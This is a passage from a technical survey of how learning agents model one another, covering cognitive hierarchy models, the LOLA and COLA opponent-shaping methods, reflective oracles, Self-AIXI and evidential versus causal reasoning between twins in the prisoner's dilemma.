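The cycle depends on what level 0 does. If level-0 players toss a fair coin, and players at higher levels also toss one when they are indifferent, then every level plays the equilibrium. But if the matcher gets a bonus of even 0.02 for matching on heads, as in the example of perturbed payoffs, he strictly prefers heads at level 1, and the same four-step cycle starts at level 2.

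An interactive POMDP is less rigid, because a player can have a prior over all the lower levels and learn which of them fits the opponent. But that prior gives no probability to an opponent at the player's own level, so if two players have the same depth, neither is guaranteed the grain of truth that Kalai and Lehrer's convergence theorem needs. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge that their agents may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent, and they leave open whether the theorem applies to these agents.

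### How many steps people take

The limit on depth matters little if the opponent also stops after a step or two, as people often seem to. In a beauty-contest game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players choose at random, their average is 50, so a level-1 player picks 33, a level-2 player picks 22 and a level-3 player picks 15. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick zero, but in experiments the group average is usually between 20 and 35.

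Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assume that a player at level k best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. The player knows the relative frequencies of these levels correctly, but believes that nobody else thinks as many steps as he does. The share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) · τᵏ / k!

so that a single number, τ, describes a whole population and is also the average number of steps. If τ is 1.5, then 22% of the players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and the rest above that. A level-2 player then expects an average of 40 and picks 27, and the model's prediction for the group average is between 33 and 34.

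Across 24 beauty-contest data sets, the estimates of τ have a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. (The paper's introduction calls 1.61 the median, but the individual estimates in its table show that it is the mean.) The estimate is 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.1 for 80-year-olds, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. Raising the stakes from $1 to $4 per person in each period roughly doubled the estimate. Across five data sets covering 60 other games, the median is 1.55, and the model fits better than Nash equilibrium in all five.

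In matching pennies, the mixture of levels also stops the cycle. If level-0 players show heads and τ is 1.5, every mismatcher from level 1 up shows tails, and so does every matcher from level 2 up. The highest levels are too rare to change anybody's best response. The players are still not in equilibrium, because 78% of mismatchers show tails and 56% of matchers show heads, and anyone who knew these figures could profit from them. Camerer and colleagues mention a similar cycle in a market-entry game, where odd and even levels make opposite choices if each responds only to the level directly below. They count this cycle against the simpler model, although that model fits the data about as well as theirs.

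They also tried letting players realise that others may be at their own level. The modeller must then find a fixed point at each level, and the predictions fit five data sets less well. So assuming that players overlook others at their own level seems to help when predicting people, even though it looks like the worst assumption in theory. The model still clearly fails in three of the games, where many people choose the equilibrium action although no number of steps leads to it.

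Low estimates of τ may reflect people's doubts about how far others will reason, rather than limits on their own reasoning. A player who could work out the equilibrium may still pick 22 if he doubts that the others will get that far. Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017), in *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*, examined such beliefs directly by asking one group of people to predict how another had played. The predictors often expected a few players to follow a naive strategy and others to best-respond to it, which supports the idea that people imagine opponents who reason to several depths.

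The evidence for finite-depth models is strongest in games that people have not played before. The survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) reports that level-k and cognitive hierarchy models often predict people's first responses to a game better than equilibrium does. But when the same group plays the beauty contest repeatedly, the average guess moves close to zero, so a modeller who fixed the opponents' depth after the first round would soon mispredict their guesses.

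### Learners that model other learners

The same truncation occurs in algorithms that learn by trial and error. Suppose a list of numbers, θ₁, determines player 1's policy, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) is player 1's expected return. A naive learner changes θ₁ in whatever direction raises V₁ fastest, treating θ₂ as fixed. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, or LOLA, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) instead have player 1 maximise

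V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∇_{θ₂} V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Here Δθ₂ is the step that player 2 would take next if it were a naive learner with step size η. So player 1's model of player 2 includes a learning rule as well as a policy. Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, player 1 can choose its policy partly for its effect on what player 2 learns. This adds a term to player 1's usual update, proportional to

(∇_{θ₂} V₁)ᵀ · ∇_{θ₁}∇_{θ₂} V₂

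The first factor is the effect of player 2's parameters on player 1's return. The second is the effect of player 1's parameters on the direction in which player 2 learns. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, if player 1's policy punishes defection, it lowers the return player 2 gets from defecting, so player 2's next learning step will be towards cooperation.

Foerster and colleagues gave each player a memory of one round, so that a policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA learners played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, and pairs of naive learners 21%. The table shows the average payoff per round to the learner named in each row, from a separate comparison. (Their payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma above minus 3, so the table adds 3 to each.)

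| | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA learner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.01 | 1.46 |
| LOLA | 1.72 | 1.96 |
| Second-order LOLA | 1.54 | 1.83 |

LOLA does better than naive learning against either opponent. Second-order LOLA assumes that its opponent is an ordinary LOLA learner, but it earns less than ordinary LOLA even against such an opponent. This suggests that learners of this kind have little reason to keep adding levels. The experiment covers only one game and only gradient-based updates. Foerster and colleagues expect that other methods could exploit LOLA unless it is an equilibrium.

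These learners could read each other's parameters. In a harder game, two players collect red and blue coins, and each loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA learners with access to the opponent's parameters picked up their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate the parameters from the opponent's behaviour, the rate fell to about 60%, only slightly better than the naive learners, who took coins regardless of colour.

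### Making the assumption consistent

When two LOLA learners meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. This mistake can raise both players' losses. Suppose they choose numbers x and y, and try to minimise (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y respectively, so each wants a large number for itself but a small sum. Naive learners stop when the sum is 1, for example when x and y are both 0.5 and each player's loss is 0. A LOLA learner predicts that if it raises its own number, the other will lower theirs by more. Two LOLA learners that start at 0.5 with a step size of 1 therefore both add 4, and each has a loss of 72.

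*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding levels makes this worse. From the same starting point, second-order learners add 12 and third-order learners add 28, and the steps keep growing as the order rises. But if the step size is small enough, the steps converge, and in the limit each learner correctly predicts the other's update.

Their alternative is to skip the levels and solve for a pair of updates f₁ and f₂ that are correct about each other. If L₁ and L₂ are the players' losses and α is the step size, the condition is

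f₁ = −α · ∇_{θ₁} L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂) and f₂ = −α · ∇_{θ₂} L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)

COLA trains two neural networks to satisfy these equations, and in the small game it succeeds even when the higher orders of LOLA diverge. Willi and colleagues proved that consistent learners can also move away from good stable outcomes, as LOLA does. Researchers had suspected that LOLA does this because its assumption about the opponent is false.

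In the example, one solution with α = 1 is for each player to add 1 − s/2, where s is the current sum. From a sum of 1, both add 0.5 and stop at a sum of 2, where each has a loss of 2 instead of 0. They predict each other correctly, but each still tries to make the other back down. Adding −2 − 2s also satisfies the equations, and two players who had learned different solutions would again mispredict each other. In practice, though, COLA tended to find similar solutions in repeated runs.

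The results are better in some other games. In an ultimatum game, COLA was the only method tested that reliably found the fair split when the step size was large. In the prisoner's dilemma, it came close to the best total payoff with a large step size, using a noisy policy that resembles tit-for-tat, but every method tested learned to defect when the step size was small. COLA also needs access to the other player's losses and parameters, which a real opponent may not provide.

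Other successors to LOLA give up on consistency or avoid the question. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes LOLA's failures to learners that push ahead because they expect the opponent to give way. Its method corrects the update so that learning provably converges to stable outcomes, but Willi and colleagues point out that it keeps LOLA's false assumption about the opponent. Model-free opponent shaping learns from experience how to influence the opponent, without assuming anything about how the opponent learns. However, according to Meulemans and colleagues, recent methods of this kind often implicitly assume that the other learners are not trying to influence their opponents too.

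## Reflective oracles: a shared fixed point that ends the regress

COLA skips the levels and solves directly for two learning steps, each based on a correct prediction of the other. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) does something similar for whole programs. The players can be programs that reason about each other to unlimited depth, and a single oracle gives them all consistent predictions.

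The device is an oracle, an imaginary black box from computability theory that answers a certain kind of question in one step. The best-known example is the halting oracle, which determines whether an ordinary program will ever stop. A program with a halting oracle can predict any ordinary program, but it can't always predict another program that has one. *New paper* (2016), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that if it could, the second program could use its own oracle to find out what the first expects and then do the opposite.

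### Questions about probabilities

A reflective oracle answers questions about probabilities, and it may answer some of them at random. Let M be a program that can toss coins and call the oracle O, and that always stops with an output of 0 or 1. A query (M, p) asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability above p, where p is a fraction between 0 and 1. The oracle is reflective if, for every query,

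P(M outputs 1) > p implies that O(M, p) is certain to be 1

P(M outputs 1) < p implies that O(M, p) is certain to be 0

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or pick one at random with any probabilities. Random answers to separate calls are independent. Since M may call O, the definition is circular. It gives a condition that the answers must meet, but no way to find them.

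The obvious threat to such an oracle is a program, L, that queries it about L's own likely output and then does the opposite. (By a standard theorem, a program can contain a description of its own code.) L queries the oracle about (L, 1/2), then outputs 0 if the answer is 1, and 1 if the answer is 0. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so L outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below 1/2, L would output 1 more than half the time, and the definition would require x to be 1. If x were above 1/2, the definition would require x to be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so x must be 1/2. L then outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the only case where the oracle may answer at random. If L used a threshold of 0.3 instead, the same reasoning shows that it would output 1 with probability 0.3.

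The oracle's other answers about L are still informative. It always answers yes when asked whether L outputs 1 with a probability above 0.49, and always answers no when asked whether that probability is above 0.51. A program can find any such probability to within 0.001 by halving the range ten times, but it can never confirm that the probability exactly equals a given number.

### Players who make one call

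An agent with two possible actions only needs to know which of them has the higher expected payoff. It can't find this out by simulating the world many times, because the world may contain other agents that are simulating it. Fallenstein and colleagues instead write a comparison program E, which outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

where u(a) is the payoff, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, from a simulated world in which the agent takes action a. E outputs 1 more than half the time exactly when action 1 is better on average. The agent doesn't run E. It calls the oracle on (E, 1/2) and takes whichever action the oracle returns. Each agent makes a single call and stops, so other agents can include it in their simulated worlds without starting an endless loop.

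In matching pennies, let 1 stand for heads. If the mismatcher shows heads with probability q, the matcher's E outputs 1 with probability (q − (1 − q) + 1)/2, which equals q. So the matcher asks the oracle whether the mismatcher is more likely to show heads than tails, and shows heads if the answer is yes. The mismatcher asks whether the matcher is more likely to show tails than heads, and also shows heads if the answer is yes. If the oracle's answers made the matcher certain to show heads, the mismatcher would be certain to show tails, and then the matcher would have to show tails too, which is a contradiction. The only consistent answers are random ones that make each player show heads half the time, so the players need no randomness of their own.

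MIRI describes the oracle's random reply as a meaningless placeholder, which seems misleading for games because the reply's probabilities have to be right. If the player who wants to match gets the earlier bonus of 0.02 when both show heads, the oracle must make his opponent show heads about 49.5% of the time instead of 50%.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in any game in which the players act once, the oracle's answers to the players' queries satisfy the definition if and only if the resulting probabilities form a Nash equilibrium. The world here is one large program that contains some agents, and an agent's opponents are an ordinary part of its environment, whereas ordinary game theory has to list the players and treat them as special objects.

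### Why such an oracle exists

For the program L, we can plot the answer the definition requires against the probability x that the oracle gives. The required answer is 1 when x is below 1/2 and 0 when x is above it. A consistent oracle is a point where this graph meets the diagonal, but the graph jumps from 1 to 0 at x = 1/2 without meeting it. If the definition allows any answer at x = 1/2, a vertical line fills the jump and crosses the diagonal at 1/2.

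The general proof does this for every program at once. Start with a table that contains a probability of answering 1 for every query, and a probability of outputting 1 for every program. The entries need not be consistent. Now revise the table by two rules:

- For a query (M, p), the new entry is 1 if the table's probability for M is above p, 0 if it is below p, and any number from 0 to 1 if it is exactly p.
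- For a program, look one step ahead. If it stops, the new entry is its output. If it takes an ordinary step, copy the entry for the program in its new state. If it tosses a coin or calls the oracle, average the entries for the two possible new states, using the table's own probability for the oracle's answer.

A table that is one of its own permitted revisions describes a reflective oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that such a table exists. The theorem requires that every table has at least one permitted revision, and that any average of two permitted revisions of the same table is also permitted. The second condition holds because any number is allowed as an entry when the probability is exactly p. The theorem also requires that limits of permitted revisions are permitted, which rules out gaps like the one in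 L's graph.

The proof doesn't show how to find the table, and there may be many such tables.

### Programs that never stop

A player who doesn't know what the others are running must also consider programs that may never stop, because no general method can separate them from the rest. Suppose a program outputs heads with probability 0.5 and tails with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever. In Wyeth and colleagues' version, the oracle must answer as if the probability of heads were some number between 0.5 and 0.8, which divides the missing 0.3 between heads and tails. Any other program that queries the oracle gets answers based on the same division, so the oracle has turned a defective program into a complete policy.

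Leike and colleagues prove that no program can use an arbitrary reflective oracle to decide whether other programs halt. Suppose a program outputs heads if a certain calculation finishes and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must assign heads a probability of 1 if the calculation finishes, but it may assign any probability, including 1, if the calculation never finishes. A probability of 1 therefore doesn't show that the calculation finishes.

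### Closing the class

Let P be the class of policies that programs with access to a fixed reflective oracle O can carry out, after O has completed them. P contains every computable policy, including the grim triggers and tit-for-tat. Each program is a finite text, so one can list them all, and after completion every program is a policy. A player can therefore give positive prior weight to every policy in P.

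At this point the construction of AIXI ran into trouble, because a weighted average of all computable environments is not itself computable. Here the average stays in the class. A program can ask the oracle for each policy's probabilities to any accuracy, multiply them by the weights, and add enough terms. So P contains a mixture ζ for which

ζ(h) ≥ w_π · π(h)

for every policy π in P and every history h, where w_π is a positive weight and π(h) is the probability that π gives to the actions in h. Wyeth and colleagues say that ζ dominates the class. This is the same inequality that limits a Bayesian's total forecasting error.

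The construction is harder if the prior weights come from program length, as AIXI's do. These weights can sum to less than 1, and a program can only approximate them from below. Wyeth and colleagues handle this with a program that uses a description of itself to query the oracle about the mixture it helps define.

P must also contain a best response to ζ. A program with the oracle can estimate each action's value to any accuracy, because discounting makes sufficiently distant rewards negligible. But even a very accurate estimate can't show that two values are exactly equal, so the program calls the oracle once on a comparison program, as before. The oracle identifies the better action if there is one, and if the two are equally good, either can be chosen.

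Leike and colleagues point out that a deterministic best response always exists, but is typically not in P. The players can only compute best responses in which the oracle breaks ties, and it may do so at random. So P doesn't have to keep growing, unlike the class of grim triggers, which did once it included tit-for-tat.

### Known games and unknown games

Two convergence theorems follow, for players with different amounts of knowledge.

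| | Known repeated game | Unknown game |
|---|---|---|
| What a player knows at the start | Its own payoffs, and that it will see everyone's actions | Neither the game nor whether there are other players |
| How it acts | It best-responds to its beliefs | It uses Thompson sampling |
| What happens | With probability 1, play eventually stays close to that of an ε-equilibrium | The probability that each player's policy is an ε-best response approaches 1 |

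In an ε-equilibrium, every player's policy is an ε-best response to the others' policies. For the known game, Wyeth and colleagues assume that each player's belief about each opponent is ζ. Since ζ dominates P and every player's best response is in P, each prior contains a grain of truth, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up showing heads about half the time, and they don't need to know each other's payoffs.

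A Bayesian who must also learn the game can get stuck, even with a grain of truth. In an example from Leike and colleagues, the matcher keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while the mismatcher always shows heads, so the matcher wins two-thirds of the rounds. The mismatcher could win every round by showing tails, tails, heads, and the matcher could do so by always showing heads. But neither tries, because both are nearly certain that they would never get another reward if they changed their routine.

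Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, avoids this by making the agent occasionally act on unlikely hypotheses. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its current weight, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again from the updated weights. Suppose the matcher keeps to his routine and the mismatcher gives 1% to the hypothesis that she can safely leave hers. As long as she always shows heads, nothing she sees will change that 1%, because both hypotheses predict the same rewards. But about once in a hundred draws, she will draw the safe hypothesis. She then shows tails when she expects him to show heads, wins, and so refutes the hypothesis that she would never be rewarded again if she left her routine.

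She has to act on each draw long enough for a plan to work. If each round of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.9, the first 44 rounds cover 99% of the total weight of all future rewards. The algorithm requires the fraction left out, here 1%, to shrink over time.

For a single agent, Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, which means that the expected gap between the agent's future reward and the most it could get approaches zero, whichever environment in the class is the true one. If all the players use policies in P, every player's personal environment belongs to the corresponding class of environments. The single-agent result therefore applies to each player, and together they approach an ε-equilibrium. Leike and colleagues left the detailed multi-agent proofs to Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

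Asymptotic optimality depends only on the rewards still available. If leaving the routine did end all rewards, a Thompson sampler would eventually leave anyway and still count as asymptotically optimal, because no policy could earn anything after that point. So the theorem doesn't show that the Bayesian was wrong to be cautious. It also doesn't require players to learn how the others would act in situations that never arise.

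The 2025 paper shares two authors with the 2016 paper and repairs several gaps in it. Leike and colleagues had said that convergence in known games followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer. Wyeth and colleagues say the earlier paper neither proved this nor explicitly constructed the class of policies, and that it wrongly required the players to know that the others were Bayesian. They also extend the oracle from outputs of 0 and 1 to any finite set of actions and percepts. For Thompson sampling, they require a prior that sums to 1 and that a program can estimate with the oracle's help, since otherwise the agent may fail to draw any hypothesis.

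### Escaping the impossibility results

Nachbar proved that four conditions cannot all hold together. P violates only one of them, purity, which requires that for every randomised policy in P, P also contains a deterministic policy whose action the randomised one always takes with at least some fixed probability.

One policy, δ, shows why purity fails. With the programs listed as T₁, T₂ and so on, δ queries the oracle in round t about whether Tₜ is more likely to show heads than tails, then does the opposite. If Tₜ is a deterministic policy, δ gives Tₜ's action in that round probability zero. Every deterministic policy in P is on the list, so none of them can be δ's companion. δ is also on the list, so in some round it queries the oracle about itself. It is then in the same position as L, and shows heads with probability exactly 1/2.

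Foster and Young's counting argument shows that exact ties between actions almost never occur when payoffs are drawn from a continuum. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theorem covers only computable games. There are only countably many of these, so the argument doesn't rule out a tie. They add that the oracle can complete programs that never stop in a way that makes the values of two actions exactly equal under ζ.

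This answers the objection by restricting the games. If the bonus is drawn from a continuous distribution after the oracle is fixed, almost certainly no program using that oracle can compute the bonus, and Foster and Young's conclusion still holds. The restriction seems reasonable for players that store their payoffs as finite strings of digits. A more practical problem is that the ties have to be exact. An agent with a good approximation to the oracle might find heads better by one part in a billion, and if it optimises exactly, it will always show heads.

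### Who chooses the oracle?

Suppose two drivers approach each other, and each earns 1 if they keep to the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. Each asks the oracle whether the other is more likely to keep right than left. Without contradicting itself, the oracle can make both keep right, both keep left, or each choose a side with probability 1/2. The first two outcomes are worth 1 to each driver, and the third is worth 0.5 on average. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of a one-round game corresponds to some reflective oracle, so the choice of oracle determines which equilibrium the players reach.

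If the drivers consult different oracles, one may keep right while the other keeps left. Both oracles satisfy the definition and each driver follows their own oracle, but they crash. Game theorists have long had to explain why players would expect the same equilibrium. Reflective oracles raise the corresponding question of why players would share an oracle.

Learning helps in simple cases. If the drivers meet repeatedly, each can learn that the other always keeps left, because every reflective oracle's class contains that policy. But an opponent with a different oracle may follow a policy outside the player's own class, and then the player has no guaranteed grain of truth. MIRI says that the framework can model agents that reach equilibrium "by their own faculties (rather than by fiat or assumption)". The agents do learn by their own faculties, but the framework still assumes that they share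 an oracle.

Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the shared oracle a critical assumption that they find hard to justify. Their best case is an agent that predicts itself, which can sensibly use one oracle for both its own behaviour and its environment. More speculatively, they suggest that people in a common culture, or parts of a single mind, might share an oracle. They also point out that an environment in the class doesn't have to use the oracle. These arguments make the assumption plausible for agents with a common origin, but less so for unrelated agents.

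### An approximation with no finishing time

No reflective oracle is computable. If one were, a program could compute the oracle's answer about the program's own behaviour, instead of calling the oracle, and then do the opposite. The program's behaviour would be deterministic, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer, and that answer would be wrong.

Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, however, meaning a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the right answers. Leike and colleagues produce these guesses with a search. At stage k, the search assigns answers to the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs the programs in those queries for k steps and checks that the results so far don't contradict the answers. If they pass, the search moves on to stage k + 1, where it may adjust the old answers slightly. If no extension passes, it goes back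 and tries other answers. A reflective oracle exists, so some path continues forever. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the search eventually stops revising its choice at any given stage.

But nobody can tell when that has happened. A program that has run for a million steps without stopping may stop at the next step and contradict an early answer. The search is also impractical, since there are about 10³⁰ ways to assign answers to just the first ten queries. Leike and colleagues nevertheless take limit-computability as a sign that practical methods could follow from their result. Wyeth and colleagues are more cautious, saying that limit-computability makes it "at least distantly plausible" that people's beliefs about each other contain a grain of truth.

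Fallenstein and colleagues show that an oracle can be computed when a finite set of programs can query it only about each other, and only a limited number of times. Finding the oracle then reduces to finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary finite game, which any equilibrium-finding algorithm can do. But this means computing the equilibrium before the players make their first query, so their own reasoning no longer explains how they reach it.

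Even with a perfect oracle, the convergence theorems don't establish when the players will have learned enough. In the known game, a player's total expected forecasting error is limited, but the errors may come very late, for example if the opponent behaves simply for a million rounds and then changes. The theorem for Thompson sampling doesn't give a rate of convergence either. The theorems also don't guarantee a good equilibrium, since defecting forever in the prisoner's dilemma is consistent with both.

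The agents in Fallenstein and colleagues' work also follow causal decision theory. To compare two actions, an agent changes its own action in the simulated world and leaves the other agents' programs as they are. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the oracle therefore always recommends defecting. Two copies of the same program will both defect, even though each can use the oracle to find out that the other will make the same choice.

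## Agents that predict their own actions along with everyone else's

Agents with a reflective oracle defect against their own copies because each takes the other's program as fixed. Meulemans and colleagues drop this assumption. In their framework, each hypothesis describes a whole universe that contains the agent, so the agent predicts its own next action in the same way as its next observation. The agent needs these self-predictions to know what other agents will expect when they try to predict it. It can also use what it knows about itself to help predict agents that resemble it.

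### Self-AIXI, and whether an agent can trust itself

Self-prediction began as a way to avoid planning. AIXI evaluates an action by working out the best continuation of every possible future. Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), looks only one step ahead. It has a weighted average of hypotheses about its environment, ξ, and a separate average, ζ, of hypotheses about which policy it is following itself. After history h it takes the action a with the highest value of

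Q(h, a) = expected discounted reward in ξ from taking a now and then behaving as ζ predicts

Repeating one step of planning can have the effect of planning many steps. At first, the agent improves slightly on the actions ζ predicts. Once ζ has learned to predict the improved actions, another step of planning on top of them amounts to two steps, and so on.

Catt et al. proved that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI if ζ gives positive weight to the policy the agent actually follows. This condition is a grain of truth about the agent itself. They didn't show that any class of policies meets it, but Wyeth et al. and Meulemans et al. later independently found one that does. A program with access to a reflective oracle can carry out Self-AIXI's policy, so the class of all such programs includes that policy.

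The proof also assumes, roughly, that the agent does not expect to behave much worse after an unfamiliar action than after a familiar one. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives an example of how this assumption can fail. An agent on an island wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink. Staying put is worth 0.5, arriving is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. If ζ gives only a 40% chance that the agent will swim after jumping in, the agent stays on the shore and never finds out that it would have swum. AIXI plans the jump and the swim together, so it does not doubt that it will swim after jumping in.

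Catt and colleagues conjectured that their assumption holds for all reasonable hypothesis classes, but Meulemans and colleagues disproved this. For an agent that always plans the same number of steps ahead, they can construct a computable environment, and a programming language for measuring the length of hypotheses, with which the agent never approaches a best response to its own beliefs, even though it has a grain of truth. They also showed that an agent avoids this failure if it plans further and further ahead as time passes.

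Some self-distrust is useful, though. In another of Wyeth's examples, a robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, and radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms with a plan to behave properly, because it plans its actions and never predicts them. A robot that predicts its own actions can learn to avoid the rooms. Wyeth suspects that the two examples place conflicting demands on an agent, and that no design will handle both perfectly. He also tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself plans almost optimally, but has since marked the theorem as broken.

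### Hypotheses about whole universes

Self-AIXI updates its beliefs about the environment only on percepts and its beliefs about its own policy only on actions. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two. A universe λ gives a probability for the agent's next action after any history, and a probability for the next percept after any history and action. The agent averages all the universes it considers into a single forecast, ρ. When it takes action a after history h, it updates the weight of each universe and then forecasts the percept e:

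w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

ρ(e | h, a) = Σ_λ w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a)

In the first line, the agent gives more weight to universes in which it was likely to act as it did. The second line uses these new weights, so an action can change the forecast both through its effects inside each universe and through what it reveals about which universe the agent is in. In a repeated game, the players choose independently in each round, given the history, in every universe the agent considers. One player's action therefore never affects the other's in the same round, and any connection between those two actions exists only in the agent's beliefs.

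The agent then follows the policy with the highest expected reward under ρ(e | h, a), which the paper calls an embedded best response. If it plans without limit, it ignores ρ's predictions of its own future actions, since it will choose those actions itself, but it still treats each action as evidence about the universe it is in. Meulemans and colleagues say such agents act as if their actions decided which universe they live in.

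### Similarity as shared information

An action tells the agent something about its environment only if it already believes that the two are related. To measure this, Meulemans and colleagues split each universe into the agent's policy π and its environment ν, which includes the other agents. They define the degree of functional similarity as

S(π, ν) = log [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ]

where w(π, ν) is the prior weight of the pair, and w(π) and w(ν) are the total weights of all universes with that policy or that environment. The average of S over all universes is the mutual information between policy and environment, a standard measure of how much one tells us about the other.

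For example, suppose an agent and another player will each cooperate or defect, and the agent thinks both actions are equally likely for either player. If it believes the other player will match its action with probability 0.9, then S is log₂(0.45/0.25), or 0.85 bits, for a universe in which they match and −2.32 bits for one in which they don't. The average is 0.53 bits. It would be 1 bit if the agent were certain they would match, and 0 if it thought their actions were independent. If S is zero for every universe, the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent with separate beliefs about its own actions and the other player's.

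"Similarity" is a slightly misleading name, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. An opponent who 90% of the time does the opposite of what the agent does also gives an average of 0.53 bits. The measure shows that the policies are related but not how, which the agent still has to know.

Expecting similarity can make learning faster. Suppose the rules of the game are known and both players follow the same policy, which has a prior weight of one in a million. An agent that considers the two policies separately gives the pair a weight of one in a trillion, so its expected forecasting errors about itself and the other player add up to at most 27.6. If it instead gives a probability of 1/2 to the other player being a copy, the limit is 14.5. These are only upper limits, and expecting similarity slows learning when the other agent is different. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the joint forecast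 is never worse than separate forecasts when averaged over all universes according to the agent's own prior.

They also argue that an agent with no special knowledge should expect some similarity. If hypotheses with shorter programs get more weight, a universe that uses one policy twice gets more weight than a universe with two unrelated policies of the same length, because its program contains the policy only once. They prove that any prior of this kind relates policies to environments, whatever programming language defines it, and that some pairs have an arbitrarily high degree of similarity. The theorem doesn't determine how much weight the agent will give to the possibility that a particular opponent is similar, which the agent needs to know before it acts.

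### Twins who don't know that they are twins

If an agent's opponent in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma matches its action with probability p, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2p and defecting has an expected payoff of 3 − 2p. Cooperating is therefore better only when p is above 3/4. Meulemans and colleagues show how experience could lead an agent to believe that p is this high.

Two agents run the same program with the same prior, so they always act alike, but neither knows that the other is a copy. They play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round, so threats and promises have no effect. Each gives a prior probability α to the other being an exact copy, and the rest to the other being a stranger whose policy was drawn independently from the same pool as its own.

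Let m be the share of policies in the pool that would have defected in every round so far. A copy was certain to match the agent's defections and a stranger would have done so with probability m, so the probability that the other is a copy is now

c = α / (α + (1 − α) · m)

If a stranger will cooperate next with probability q, then cooperating is worth 2(c + (1 − c)q) and defecting is worth 1 + 2(1 − c)q. The terms with q cancel, and cooperation is better whenever c is above 1/2. (If q is 1/2, a stranger matches the agent half the time, and a c of 1/2 gives a p of exactly 3/4.)

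Suppose that 5% of the pool never stops defecting against a defector, and that in each round half of the other remaining defectors stop. With α at 0.1, c rises from 10% at the start to 40% after three rounds and 50.4% after four, so both agents defect four times and cooperate from the fifth round on. If the other player had been a stranger who defected again, the agent would have lost 1 in that round and then known that it was not playing against a copy.

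If α is below about 0.048, c never reaches 1/2, and the twins defect forever. Their prior determines the outcome, as it did for the players with grim triggers. Meulemans and colleagues favour a large α because a universe with two copies is simpler. This is a good reason to think α isn't tiny, but it doesn't determine the value. There are many possible strangers, and their combined weight counts against the copy hypothesis. The value also depends on how many bits the programming language needs to specify the same policy again, compared with specifying another policy. In this example, five extra bits for the copy hypothesis would be enough to make the twins defect forever.

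Meulemans and colleagues describe an ordinary Bayesian agent that doesn't know the rules of its world and gives probability α to an environment that copies whatever it does. It starts cooperating under the same condition as the twins, but it believes that its cooperation causes the other player's. This belief is false, and simplicity gives less reason to hold it. Wyeth reports a related equivalence, for agents that use a reflective oracle, between predicting actions and percepts separately, as Self-AIXI does, and predicting them jointly. Each method gives any history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. He concludes that the choice between them is essentially an inductive bias, since Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is part of its world and a joint predictor can learn that it isn't. But a difference in inductive bias can matter a lot when a few bits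 of prior weight determine whether twins cooperate or defect forever.

### Evidence or intervention

The twins cooperate only because they follow evidential decision theory. A causal agent with the same hypotheses and prior would treat the action it is considering as an intervention, a change made from outside that carries no information about the universe. It would therefore use only percepts to update the weights of its hypotheses. The probability r that it assigns to the other player cooperating is then the same whichever action it considers. Its expected payoff is 2r for cooperating and 1 + 2r for defecting, so it defects even if it is certain that it is playing against its twin.

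The best argument for the causal view is that the agent's choice doesn't affect its twin, and defecting earns 1 more whatever the twin does. A friend who could see the twin's move would recommend defecting in either case. Evidential twins earn more than causal twins, but a causal theorist can reply that they were lucky to have cooperative opponents and that each would have earned still more by defecting.

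Defenders of evidential decision theory reply that nobody can be lucky in this way. Twins always act alike, so an agent shouldn't count on the outcome worth 3 when it compares its options. The agent knows before it chooses that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues also cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who has constructed cases in which causal decision theory recommends a plan and later recommends abandoning it.

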